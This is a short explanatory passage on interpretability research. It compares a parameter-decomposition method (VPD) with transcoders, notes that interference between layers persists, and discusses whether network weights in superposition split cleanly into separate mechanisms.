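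VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way with the same number of active parts. The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods for the same objective, although VPD was less sensitive to changes in how they tested it. Some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along their direction or against it.

Decomposition doesn't remove interference between layers. Pieces in different layers still affect each other through the crowded residual stream, and Turner and colleagues expect the virtual weights between them to include false connections of the same kind. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish a piece's activation from its importance, because many pieces activate on an input without affecting the final prediction.

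Olah and colleagues also question whether the weights of a network in superposition are a sum of separate mechanisms. Suppose that two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding a separate weight of 2 for each would give 4. The shared weight could count as one component, but when the directions overlap only partly, the features share some of the weight and need different values for the rest, so it is less clear where one component ends and the next begins.
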